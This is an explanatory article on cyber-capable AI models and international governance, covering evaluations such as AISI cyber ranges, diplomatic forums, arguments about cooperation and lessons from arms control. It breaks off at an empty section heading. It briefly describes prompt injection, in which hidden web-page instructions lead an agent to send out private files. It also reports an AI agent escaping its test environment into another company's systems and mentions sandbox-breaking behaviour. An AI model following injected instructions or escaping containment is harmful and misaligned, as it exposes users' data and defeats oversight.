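# Cybersecurity in international AI governance: forums and cooperation on cyber-capable AI

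## What is cyber-capable AI, and why did it become a matter for diplomats?

Cyber-capable AI can do substantial parts of the work of finding, exploiting or repairing software flaws with little human help. Weaker tools were already in use in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform attack and defence in computer networks within months. Similar concerns came from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to global finance, and from the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Governments now argue over who may use these systems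 and what states could promise one another about them.

### One flaw and its two uses

An invented example introduces most of the vocabulary. A volunteer maintains a small free program that opens image files. Makers of phones, web browsers and hospital scanners have built it into their products because writing their own would waste effort. Each image file begins with a number that gives its size, and the program sets aside that much memory before copying the picture in. The volunteer forgot to make the program check that the number is correct. If a file holds more data than the number indicates, the program writes the excess into neighbouring memory.

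The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. By itself, it may only crash the program. To do more, an attacker must work out how to shape the surplus data so that the computer carries out the attacker's instructions. A file that does this is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. Noticing the missing check and building the file are separate skills, and a person or an AI model may be much better at one than the other.

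Until the volunteer learns of the flaw, no repair exists, and security specialists call the flaw a zero-day. The repair, called a patch, takes one line of code here. Getting it to everyone takes far longer, because the volunteer has to publish a new version, each manufacturer has to put it into its own product, and each hospital has to install the update. Publishing the new version also helps attackers, who can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. Researchers therefore usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately, allow time for a repair, and only then publish the details.

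A researcher who reports a software flaw and a criminal who exploits it need the same knowledge. Researchers can also use a working exploit to prove to a busy maintainer that the flaw is real. This overlap is called "dual use" in cybersecurity, and because of it, developers have no simple way to build an AI model that helps only defenders.

Attackers and defenders face different work once they know about a flaw. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, described a race in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* between attackers trying to reach a flaw and defenders trying to identify it, fix it and spread the fix. An attacker can win by reaching a single hospital that is slow to install the fix. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said in the same interview that operators of critical infrastructure may run their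 systems for months or years without stopping them for updates. Some software has also outlived the company that wrote it, so nobody is left to issue a patch. Both men hoped that AI would eventually favour defenders, after a dangerous period in which old flaws are found faster than anyone can repair them, but they did not expect this to go smoothly. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, was more pessimistic in September. According to Martin, Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably increase as a result.

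### The models of spring 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It was not built specifically for hacking. Anthropic reported that, when a user directed it to, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One of the flaws had been in open-source code used worldwide for 27 years. Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their own software. The model's ability to exploit flaws influenced that decision more than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop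 exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into complete chains of attack.

A company that describes its own product as dangerously powerful is also advertising it, so tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, carried particular weight. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The simpler kind, a "capture the flag" task, requires a model to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

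The harder kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a long series of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range was easier than most real targets in several respects: the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not tell from this test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

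The institute soon revised its figures upward. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 it also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had done. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and also estimates the pace of change. It measures the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes with 80% reliability. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is uncertain because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could not measure the limit of its ability.

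GPT-5.5 matters because it came from a second company within weeks of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, since the release of GPT-5.5 had led to no catastrophe. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on that question.

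Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reached different conclusions about the two skills. For building exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

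The reviewers were much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The increase may reflect a better model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of free software for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI judged that the model was probably better at discovery because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying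 which flaws were serious. That gain is less dramatic than the announcement suggested, but it is useful where people have little time to check reports.

The jump followed earlier gains. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* traced sophisticated cyber capabilities through the models of 2025 and noted a marked rise with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. IAPS, the policy institute that published it, urged governments to treat the trend as a national security risk.

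### How things stood in December 2026

By the end of the year, Mythos Preview was no longer the model to measure others against. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK's AISI on 1 December, describes tests on the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weaknesses deliberately planted for the model to find. It also has stronger security controls, and specialists reviewed its design as they would a real company's. Both OpenAI models breached the range in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

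Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It cautioned that no security team was watching the simulated network, that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with attacks. The NCSC nonetheless called the result a major step change and told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

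Tests on real software also show growing capability, but with limits. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely deployed database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, and fully hardened targets withstood attack. On tasks that test evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%. This lack of improvement deserves more attention than it has received, because most of AISI's published ranges have had no defenders to evade.

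There is less evidence for comparing companies. AISI's Zero Energy report covers only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test others. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of long, multi-stage operations, gives a rough ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% when Irregular tested it, while figures Epoch AI collected in June put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at zero. Both of those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the ranking is weak evidence of how good Anthropic's or Google's best systems were at the end of the year.

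Anthropic released its current pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology; Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass a check. The public can therefore already use a system with these hacking abilities, though filters restrict access to them. When the first Fable model launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block harmless requests too. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and the company maintains that its protection is as strong as before, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

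No such layer holds for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper, with a long attack simulation costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's models.

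AISI published a follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new ranges, the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved in June for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The lag has held roughly steady, but the skill level of the strongest restricted model of early summer is now openly available.

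It is harder to say how far this has affected actual victims, and the British evidence changed within a month. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. He pointed out that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation.

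Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. By late November, the agency had not reported the wave of attacks through newly discovered flaws that Horne and others fear.

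### Why a software flaw crosses borders

The image program in the invented example runs in hospitals on every continent. A flaw found in one hospital's copy is present in all the others, and the volunteer's patch protects a foreign ministry as well as its rivals. States therefore depend on each other's diligence, even if they would prefer not to.

They saw that diligence fail in 2017, when a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide until a young researcher found a way to switch it off. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites both this attack and a second outbreak weeks later. Buchanan attributed the first to North Korea and the second to Russia, and estimated that the second probably caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both attacks grew so large because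 they spread automatically, which is one reason he takes the automation of further steps seriously.

An attacker can work from any country and route an operation through several others. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation and for whom, is slow and open to dispute, and a government that gets it wrong may retaliate against the wrong state. Non-state actors such as criminal gangs complicate attribution further. Google has reported that one such group used AI to find a flaw in its software, and cheap open models make similar help available to groups that could never have hired experts.

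The concentration of supply also made cyber-capable AI a matter for diplomats. The Chatham House analysis predicts that the next advance of this size will come only from the United States or China. When Mythos Preview appeared, the named partners with access were mainly American technology companies and banks. Most governments and central banks had no access, and some feared they would depend on American firms for their security. In May, the United States and China said they would reopen official talks on AI safety.

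Diplomats have several instruments for such problems. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. A cyber norm is a non-binding expectation about how states should use computer networks. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that states will misread each other, for example through a hotline, a contact list or advance notice. A forum is a standing or recurring meeting where states negotiate over any of these. A treaty could require a government that learns of the flaw in the image program to tell the volunteer, while a norm could only create an expectation that it will. A contact list would give officials in one country someone to call in another when the exploit begins to spread.

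## Should cybersecurity be at the centre of international AI governance?

Treaties, norms, contact lists and forums take up the time of a limited number of diplomats and technical experts. If governments make cybersecurity central to their AI talks, they will have less time for biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, or the effects of AI on work and rights. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, cautioned that global governance is slow and costly, and that states cannot sensibly use it for every cross-border problem. Supporters give several reasons for making cybersecurity central, and a reader can accept some without the others.

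### Common enemies and shared economies

One reason is that rival states may have a common enemy in non-state actors who misuse AI. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as harm to children or lost jobs. She thinks misuse offers China and the United States their clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

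A collection of essays from an unofficial dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the reasoning in more detail. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan warned of "safety arbitrage": if only one country makes its models refuse dangerous requests, attackers will turn to the other country's models. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, added that neither government would have to limit its own AI development. They would only have to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties, which is much easier to ask of a rival.

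The shared-enemy argument works only if governments regard the same groups as enemies. Qi Haotian, who favours cooperation, conceded in his reply to Chan that companies, researchers and individual developers often stand between state regulation and non-state use. Some criminals also operate from countries that leave them alone, and a government that tolerates a ransomware gang because it robs only foreigners has little reason to help catch it. The argument is therefore more convincing for terrorists who might attack anyone than for the gangs behind much everyday cybercrime. It also does not single out cybersecurity, since Xiao names cyber and biological misuse together as "logical starting points".

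A second argument is based on trade. Yang and Zhang, professors of operations and of law, published *The global AI threat has arrived* (2026) in Project Syndicate two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They described a hypothetical cyberattack that paralyses China's energy system and closes its factories. Other countries would soon run short of medicines and industrial parts, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and prices would rise. Yang and Zhang therefore argued that the United States cannot protect itself by securing only American companies. They called this "mutual assured economic disruption" and thought it should lead both governments to negotiate.

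Like Sulmeyer and Buchanan, they expected repairs to lag behind attacks, and they attributed much of the delay to company budgets and approvals.

Yang and Zhang mainly compare cyberattacks with Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz during its 2026 war with the United States, which disrupted the world economy and pushed President Trump towards a ceasefire. This analogy creates a difficulty for their argument, because economic interdependence gave the weaker side a weapon. A state that trades little, or that will accept heavy losses, might draw the same lesson about cyberattacks. A criminal gang would not consider the damage to world trade. Yang and Zhang's wording also recalls nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side knowing who attacked it, but attribution in cyberspace is slow. They make a good case that countries have a stake in each other's defences, and so should share repairs and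 warnings, but they give less reason to expect restraint.

### Evidence and institutions that already exist

Negotiators discussing cyberattacks can draw on test results, counts of repaired flaws and reports from national agencies, whereas discussions of an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control concern events that have not happened. In 2023 and 2024, an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, assessed 38 possible future AI risks and ranked AI making cyberattacks easier as the most important.

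Security teams at AI companies have traced some hostile use of their models to particular groups, sometimes before any harm occurred. Rice and Lindsey Curtet concluded from this that governments could hold users to account as well as regulate developers. That would require companies to share what they see, which they now do only in part.

Much of the evidence is still indirect. Tests on simulated networks measure a model's skill, and patch counts measure repair work, but neither measures how many people AI-assisted attacks have harmed, and many victims never report a breach. There is also a risk that governments will deal with the dangers they hear about while those that developers conceal go unregulated, which *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) calls "governance by streetlight".

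The central argument of Rice and Lindsey Curtet's blueprint is that cybersecurity also has institutions that other AI risks lack. They wrote it for the Paris Peace Forum, which brings together governments, companies and civil society, in preparation for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It draws on five workshops and a survey of 50 people from 20 countries, most of them in Europe and North America.

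They pointed out that diplomats could build on existing cooperation. States agree that international law applies to cyberspace and have accepted eleven voluntary norms. Technical teams help each other through FIRST, a worldwide network of incident responders. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has 68 members, and INTERPOL's cyber centre has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries since 2017.

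The blueprint offers a five-step method for deciding whether a new risk needs a new agreement:

1. Check whether the risk falls within the scope of an existing cybersecurity framework.
2. Assess whether the measures in that framework reduce the risk in all its dimensions.
3. Identify the gaps, and ask whether changes to the framework could close them.
4. Compare the costs of adapting the old framework with those of creating a new one.
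5. Choose between them and draw up a plan to put the choice into practice.

In a hypothetical case, a gang uses an open-weight model to break into hospitals. The first step is simple, because cybercrime treaties cover break-ins and states are expected to cooperate against criminal use of networks under one of the eleven norms. At the second step, officials would see that these instruments help police exchange evidence but place no clear duty on the company that released the model. At the third, they might propose that developers warn national response teams before releasing a model with strong hacking skills. They would then have to decide whether this modest change was enough or whether the danger justified years of negotiation over a new treaty. The five steps put the questions in a sensible order, but officials would still have to make that judgement. Rice and Lindsey Curtet called the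 method provisional and said it needed testing.

They preferred adaptation because they expected AI to change the speed and number of attacks and the range of people able to carry them out, but not the basic nature of cyber risk. Their evidence predates models that can find zero-days in every major operating system. Even so, this premise has held up better than might be expected, since the AI-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 still relied on familiar weaknesses.

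Speed alone could still overwhelm existing institutions. A disclosure procedure designed for a few reports a month may fail when a volunteer maintainer receives hundreds. Some institutions also have narrow purposes. Chatham House describes a loose network through which the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others share information about AI risks, and notes that its members did not design it for political action. The network would need strengthening before it could help in a crisis.

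Some of the blueprint's backers also have a commercial interest in its advice. It recommends that organisations widely adopt AI for cyber defence, and three of the companies that helped to fund it, Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure, sell security products. The advice may well be good, but buyers should know about this funding.

### Could cooperation on cyber risks lead to more?

Some supporters value cooperation on cybersecurity mainly because it might lead to broader cooperation on AI. In the exchange with Chan, Qi recommended small, separate projects through which officials could build working-level trust by practice, which a declaration would not provide. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly proposes that the two countries begin by exchanging research and plans, and consider red lines or limits on releasing models only after they have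 rebuilt some trust. Officials could also use the contacts they made while dealing with software flaws if an AI system malfunctioned.

Mythos Preview has already led some people from concerns about cyber risk to broader ones. In May, the newsletter AI Safety in China described a Chinese article that cited the model as an example of fast-growing capabilities and warned that loss of control over AI could cause crises in nuclear, biological and financial security.

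But early failures can also shape later talks. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalled in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial advantage. The agreement did not last, partly because it depended on judging intent, and neither side trusted the other to do that.

The United States and China already quarrel over the cybersecurity of AI. According to Xiao, American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Talks about protecting hospitals could easily turn into an argument about these accusations. Before 2026 the two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, so there is little direct evidence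 of whether cooperation on one AI risk makes later agreements easier.

### Would states give up the tools?

Governments also attack computer networks. An exploit is valuable to an intelligence agency only until the software's maker fixes the flaw it uses, so an agency that reports the flaw loses the exploit. States keep their hacking programmes secret, so outsiders know little about how far AI has changed them.

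The limited evidence suggests that governments see such models as strategic assets. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* reported that the Chinese security company 360 revealed its own system, Tulongfeng, after Mythos appeared. China Books Review's *Before parity* asserted that China was "undoubtedly" using its full intelligence apparatus against Mythos, which is plausible but which outsiders cannot check.

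The same official may want both protection and advantage. Yang and Zhang noted that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly welcomed Mythos as a breakthrough that could help keep America ahead of China. He also warned that AI could enable large-scale attacks on American banks, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026).

Supporters of cooperation can reply that many useful agreements would not limit state arsenals. Two governments could exchange warnings about criminal groups while their spies continued to work against each other. The reply is sound, but such agreements would exempt the best-funded attackers, so they could not do much about state espionage or sabotage, which are among the dangers governments fear most.

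### Is AI the real problem?

A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) traces today's insecurity to older failures of markets and diplomacy. Companies treat security as a business decision and often underestimate the likely losses. Small firms and public bodies cannot afford good protection, as recent attacks on water facilities in Michigan showed. Attackers abroad face few penalties, so they have little reason to stop. Attackers use AI tools to exploit these conditions, but the tools did not create them. The commentary predicts that attackers will ignore rules about AI as they have ignored cyber norms.

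It recommends tax incentives, regulation, insurance requirements, government purchasing rules and real consequences for hostile states. Most of these measures don't need an international agreement on AI.

The commentary is less clear about how much AI has changed. It first states that hacking tools alter the balance of risk and cost that has shaped cybersecurity for decades, but concludes that they "do not immediately change" it. The first view seems closer to the evidence. A company that left an obscure flaw unrepaired could once hope that no skilled attacker would spend weeks looking for it, but cheap automated searches make that hope less realistic.

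AI products are also adding new weaknesses. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal described AI agents with access to all of a user's files and online accounts at a panel in February, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026). He argued that no company would have accepted ordinary software with such access five years earlier. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent asked to summarise the page may follow them and send private files to a stranger.

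This objection is strong against the idea that a new agreement on AI models could fix cybersecurity by itself, but weaker against putting cybersecurity on the agenda. A company's neglect can harm people in other countries, and governments could coordinate their product rules so that manufacturers do not sell insecure devices wherever standards are lowest.

### What might a cyber focus leave out?

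Other dangers continued to grow while Mythos drew attention to hacking. Lowy Institute's *AI danger no longer myth, it's called Mythos* points to biological and chemical weapons. Suppliers have long sold the building blocks for new pathogens online, but few people knew how to put them together, and AI can now supply much of that knowledge. Chan also singled out biological weapons as a particularly worrying use of AI by non-state actors. The Paris Peace Forum's respondents regarded cyber misuse as consistently serious but rarely as the worst threat, and tended to rank it below chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

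Poorer countries may have other priorities. Qi argued that rules focused only on restricting AI could hold back late-developing economies and widen the technology gap. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes AI risk as a pyramid with frontier dangers at the tip, which implies that most of governance would concern the risks below it.

Some of these subjects overlap with cybersecurity. Xiao cites a test in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The incident was both a loss of control and an intrusion into another company's systems, so a channel for reporting cyber incidents would have been useful. Rights overlap with cybersecurity too. Security specialists try to keep data confidential, accurate and available,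 and people who depend on private messages or public services need all three. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told the Digital Watch panel that privacy and security support each other.

The overlap with biological risk is smaller. Stopping an engineered pathogen requires DNA order screening, disease surveillance and vaccines, which involve different laboratories, companies and ministries. Even an active cyber forum would not provide these. So far, cybersecurity has not pushed biological risk out of the discussion. Recent proposals for talks between Washington and Beijing usually include both. The danger is that governments could assign too little staff and money to biological risk once talks begin, but there is little public evidence on how they divide these resources.

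### When security becomes a reason to exclude

Komaitis (2026), in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, warned that governments have for years used security to justify keeping data inside national borders, restricting platforms and tightening control over networks, often by exaggerating the threat. Mythos gives them a better justification. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expected security agencies to take over AI policy if civilian bodies lacked the capacity to respond. Those agencies tend towards secrecy and central control, and the public might have little chance to challenge their decisions.

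Chinese observers fear exclusion too. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) responded to a US congressional report about China's acquisition of AI technology, cautioning that raising barriers in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. Many countries are already outside the discussion. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined.

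Governments can use the word "security" to mean different things. Song and Pehamberger (2026) contrast the common Western view of cyberspace as a shared good, often with an emphasis on human rights, with China's emphasis on absolute state sovereignty over its own part of cyberspace. Delegations from both sides could endorse a statement on secure AI while one meant the safety of users and the other meant the state's control over information. A list of specific acts, such as attacks on hospital networks, would leave less room for differing interpretations.

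Komaitis accepts that the threat is now real but rejects isolation as the remedy. He argues that countries without access to advanced defensive tools become easier targets, and that attackers can then use those countries' machines to reach others. If he is right, a government that takes cyber risk seriously has a selfish reason to share defensive tools widely. His argument does not cover how to share these dual-use tools safely.

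### The case for resilience

Another group of critics would emphasise preparing society for capable AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and explained the view behind it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think it unwise to rely only on making models behave well or preventing their spread. They favour a broad set of defences, and argue that "resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central".

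The word "resilience" has become fashionable, and its meaning has become less clear. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reported that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. In cybersecurity, at least, resilience can be described concretely. A resilient hospital installs security updates quickly, keeps its scanners on a separate network, stores backups that an intruder cannot reach, and trains staff to work on paper for a few days. These measures help whether the attacker uses Mythos, an open Chinese model or no AI at all, and they don't require anyone to verify that a foreign government is keeping its commitments.

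The spread of open-weight models strengthens the case for resilience, because an agreement to restrict closed models would not cover them. But Kapoor and colleagues, who advocate resilience, also identify an obstacle to it. They believe that human and organisational change, more than AI capabilities, will limit the speed of social transformation. The slow budgets and approvals that delay AI adoption also delay security repairs, and a criminal with a rented server faces far fewer of them. Organisations are also adding new risks. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warned that American critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could safeguard it.

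Resilience and diplomacy are only partly alternatives. A hospital may depend on a volunteer in another country to write a software fix, and on foreign agencies to warn it that an attack is spreading. International agreements could pay to maintain shared software or speed up warnings. If governments accept the resilience argument, they should negotiate less about promises not to build or release certain models and more about practical help with defence.

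### First topic, most important topic or template?

People who call for cybersecurity to be "central" may mean that governments should discuss it first, that it is the most serious AI risk, or that governments should deal with other AI risks the same way they deal with cybersecurity. The evidence for these claims varies considerably.

There is a reasonable case for putting cybersecurity first in international AI governance. In early May, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about possible AI talks with the United States. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* interpreted this as the first clear return of AI safety to the two countries' public agenda since 2024. Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for such talks by feasibility and value. The seven former US officials thought only two had a better than even chance of leading to a productive dialogue: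 nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Among all 13 experts, however, the topics rated highest on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

The poll is small, and Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts. It still suggests that cybersecurity is only one of the options, even as a starting point. Singer would start with methods of testing models for extreme risks, and according to ChinaFile, there is a small but real chance of an early agreement on screening synthetic DNA.

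The claim that cybersecurity matters most is much harder to defend. The OECD's experts ranked cyberattacks first, while the Paris Peace Forum's respondents tended to rank weapons of mass destruction above them, and neither ranking measures expected harm. Cyberattacks are more frequent, and they can kill people by closing hospitals or cutting off power. But damage to computer systems is usually easier to reverse than the spread of a contagious pathogen. A government that thinks a pandemic would be worse can still sensibly begin with cyber risk, because agreement is easier there.

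Cybersecurity has serious limits as a template for other AI risks. Rice and Lindsey Curtet hoped that their five steps could later guide policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The same questions would apply to those risks but might need different answers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins described Mythos as "in some ways, easy to deal with", since companies such as Mozilla could use a private version to repair their software before others gained access. A few weeks' warning might have been enough for those repairs. Contact lists and incident reports would also help in a biological emergency, but governments would need vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance too, and would have to start work on them long before the dangerous model appeared.

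## What does arms control teach about limiting cyber-capable AI?

Arms control consists of treaties and informal understandings in which states restrict the weapons they develop, own or use. Such agreements are rare, and states usually compete in military technology without them. The cases in which rivals did hold back give some idea of what a limit on cyber-capable AI would need.

### What made past agreements possible

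In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts at restraint from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern missile treaties, and explain the results by two criteria, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of making a crisis worse. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree clearly on what is forbidden, comply, and check on each other, and on how many of them have to take part.

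A weapon's military value usually matters most in whether states agree to limit it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Gas is useful too, since soldiers who fear it must fight in masks that make it harder to breathe, see and aim. Most states still gave it up, partly because an enemy could retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth consider this fear of retaliation much more important than legal obligation. They found that states have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises, and that an agreement's legal status had little bearing on its success.

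Simple rules lasted longest in war. States have mostly respected complete bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, while rules that let aircraft and submarines attack only some targets collapsed once the fighting became serious. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but only two governments had to agree on them, and the rules applied to peacetime stockpiles.

Those two governments also found ways around the main difficulty with inspection, which is that letting a rival inspect a site may show it where to strike. Under several of their treaties, each side monitored the other's compliance itself, for example by satellite. Some agreements limited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because observers could see the missiles but not what they carried.

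Many writers on AI have looked to this nuclear history for a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found that verification was a dominant concern. AI is software, it changes quickly, and private companies build most of it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

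One of Hatz's warnings applies directly to cyber-capable AI. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have placed all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. According to one of the works she reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. China would probably be just as suspicious of an offer to freeze hacking models while American companies lead.

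States have often found a shared interest in cooperating after a shared fright. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, though he acknowledges that states acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. He also saw signs in mid-2026 that alarm about cybersecurity after Mythos Preview was changing governments' calculations. That alarm came from a demonstration of what a model could do, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was created after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

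### Counting launchers, exploits and copies of a model

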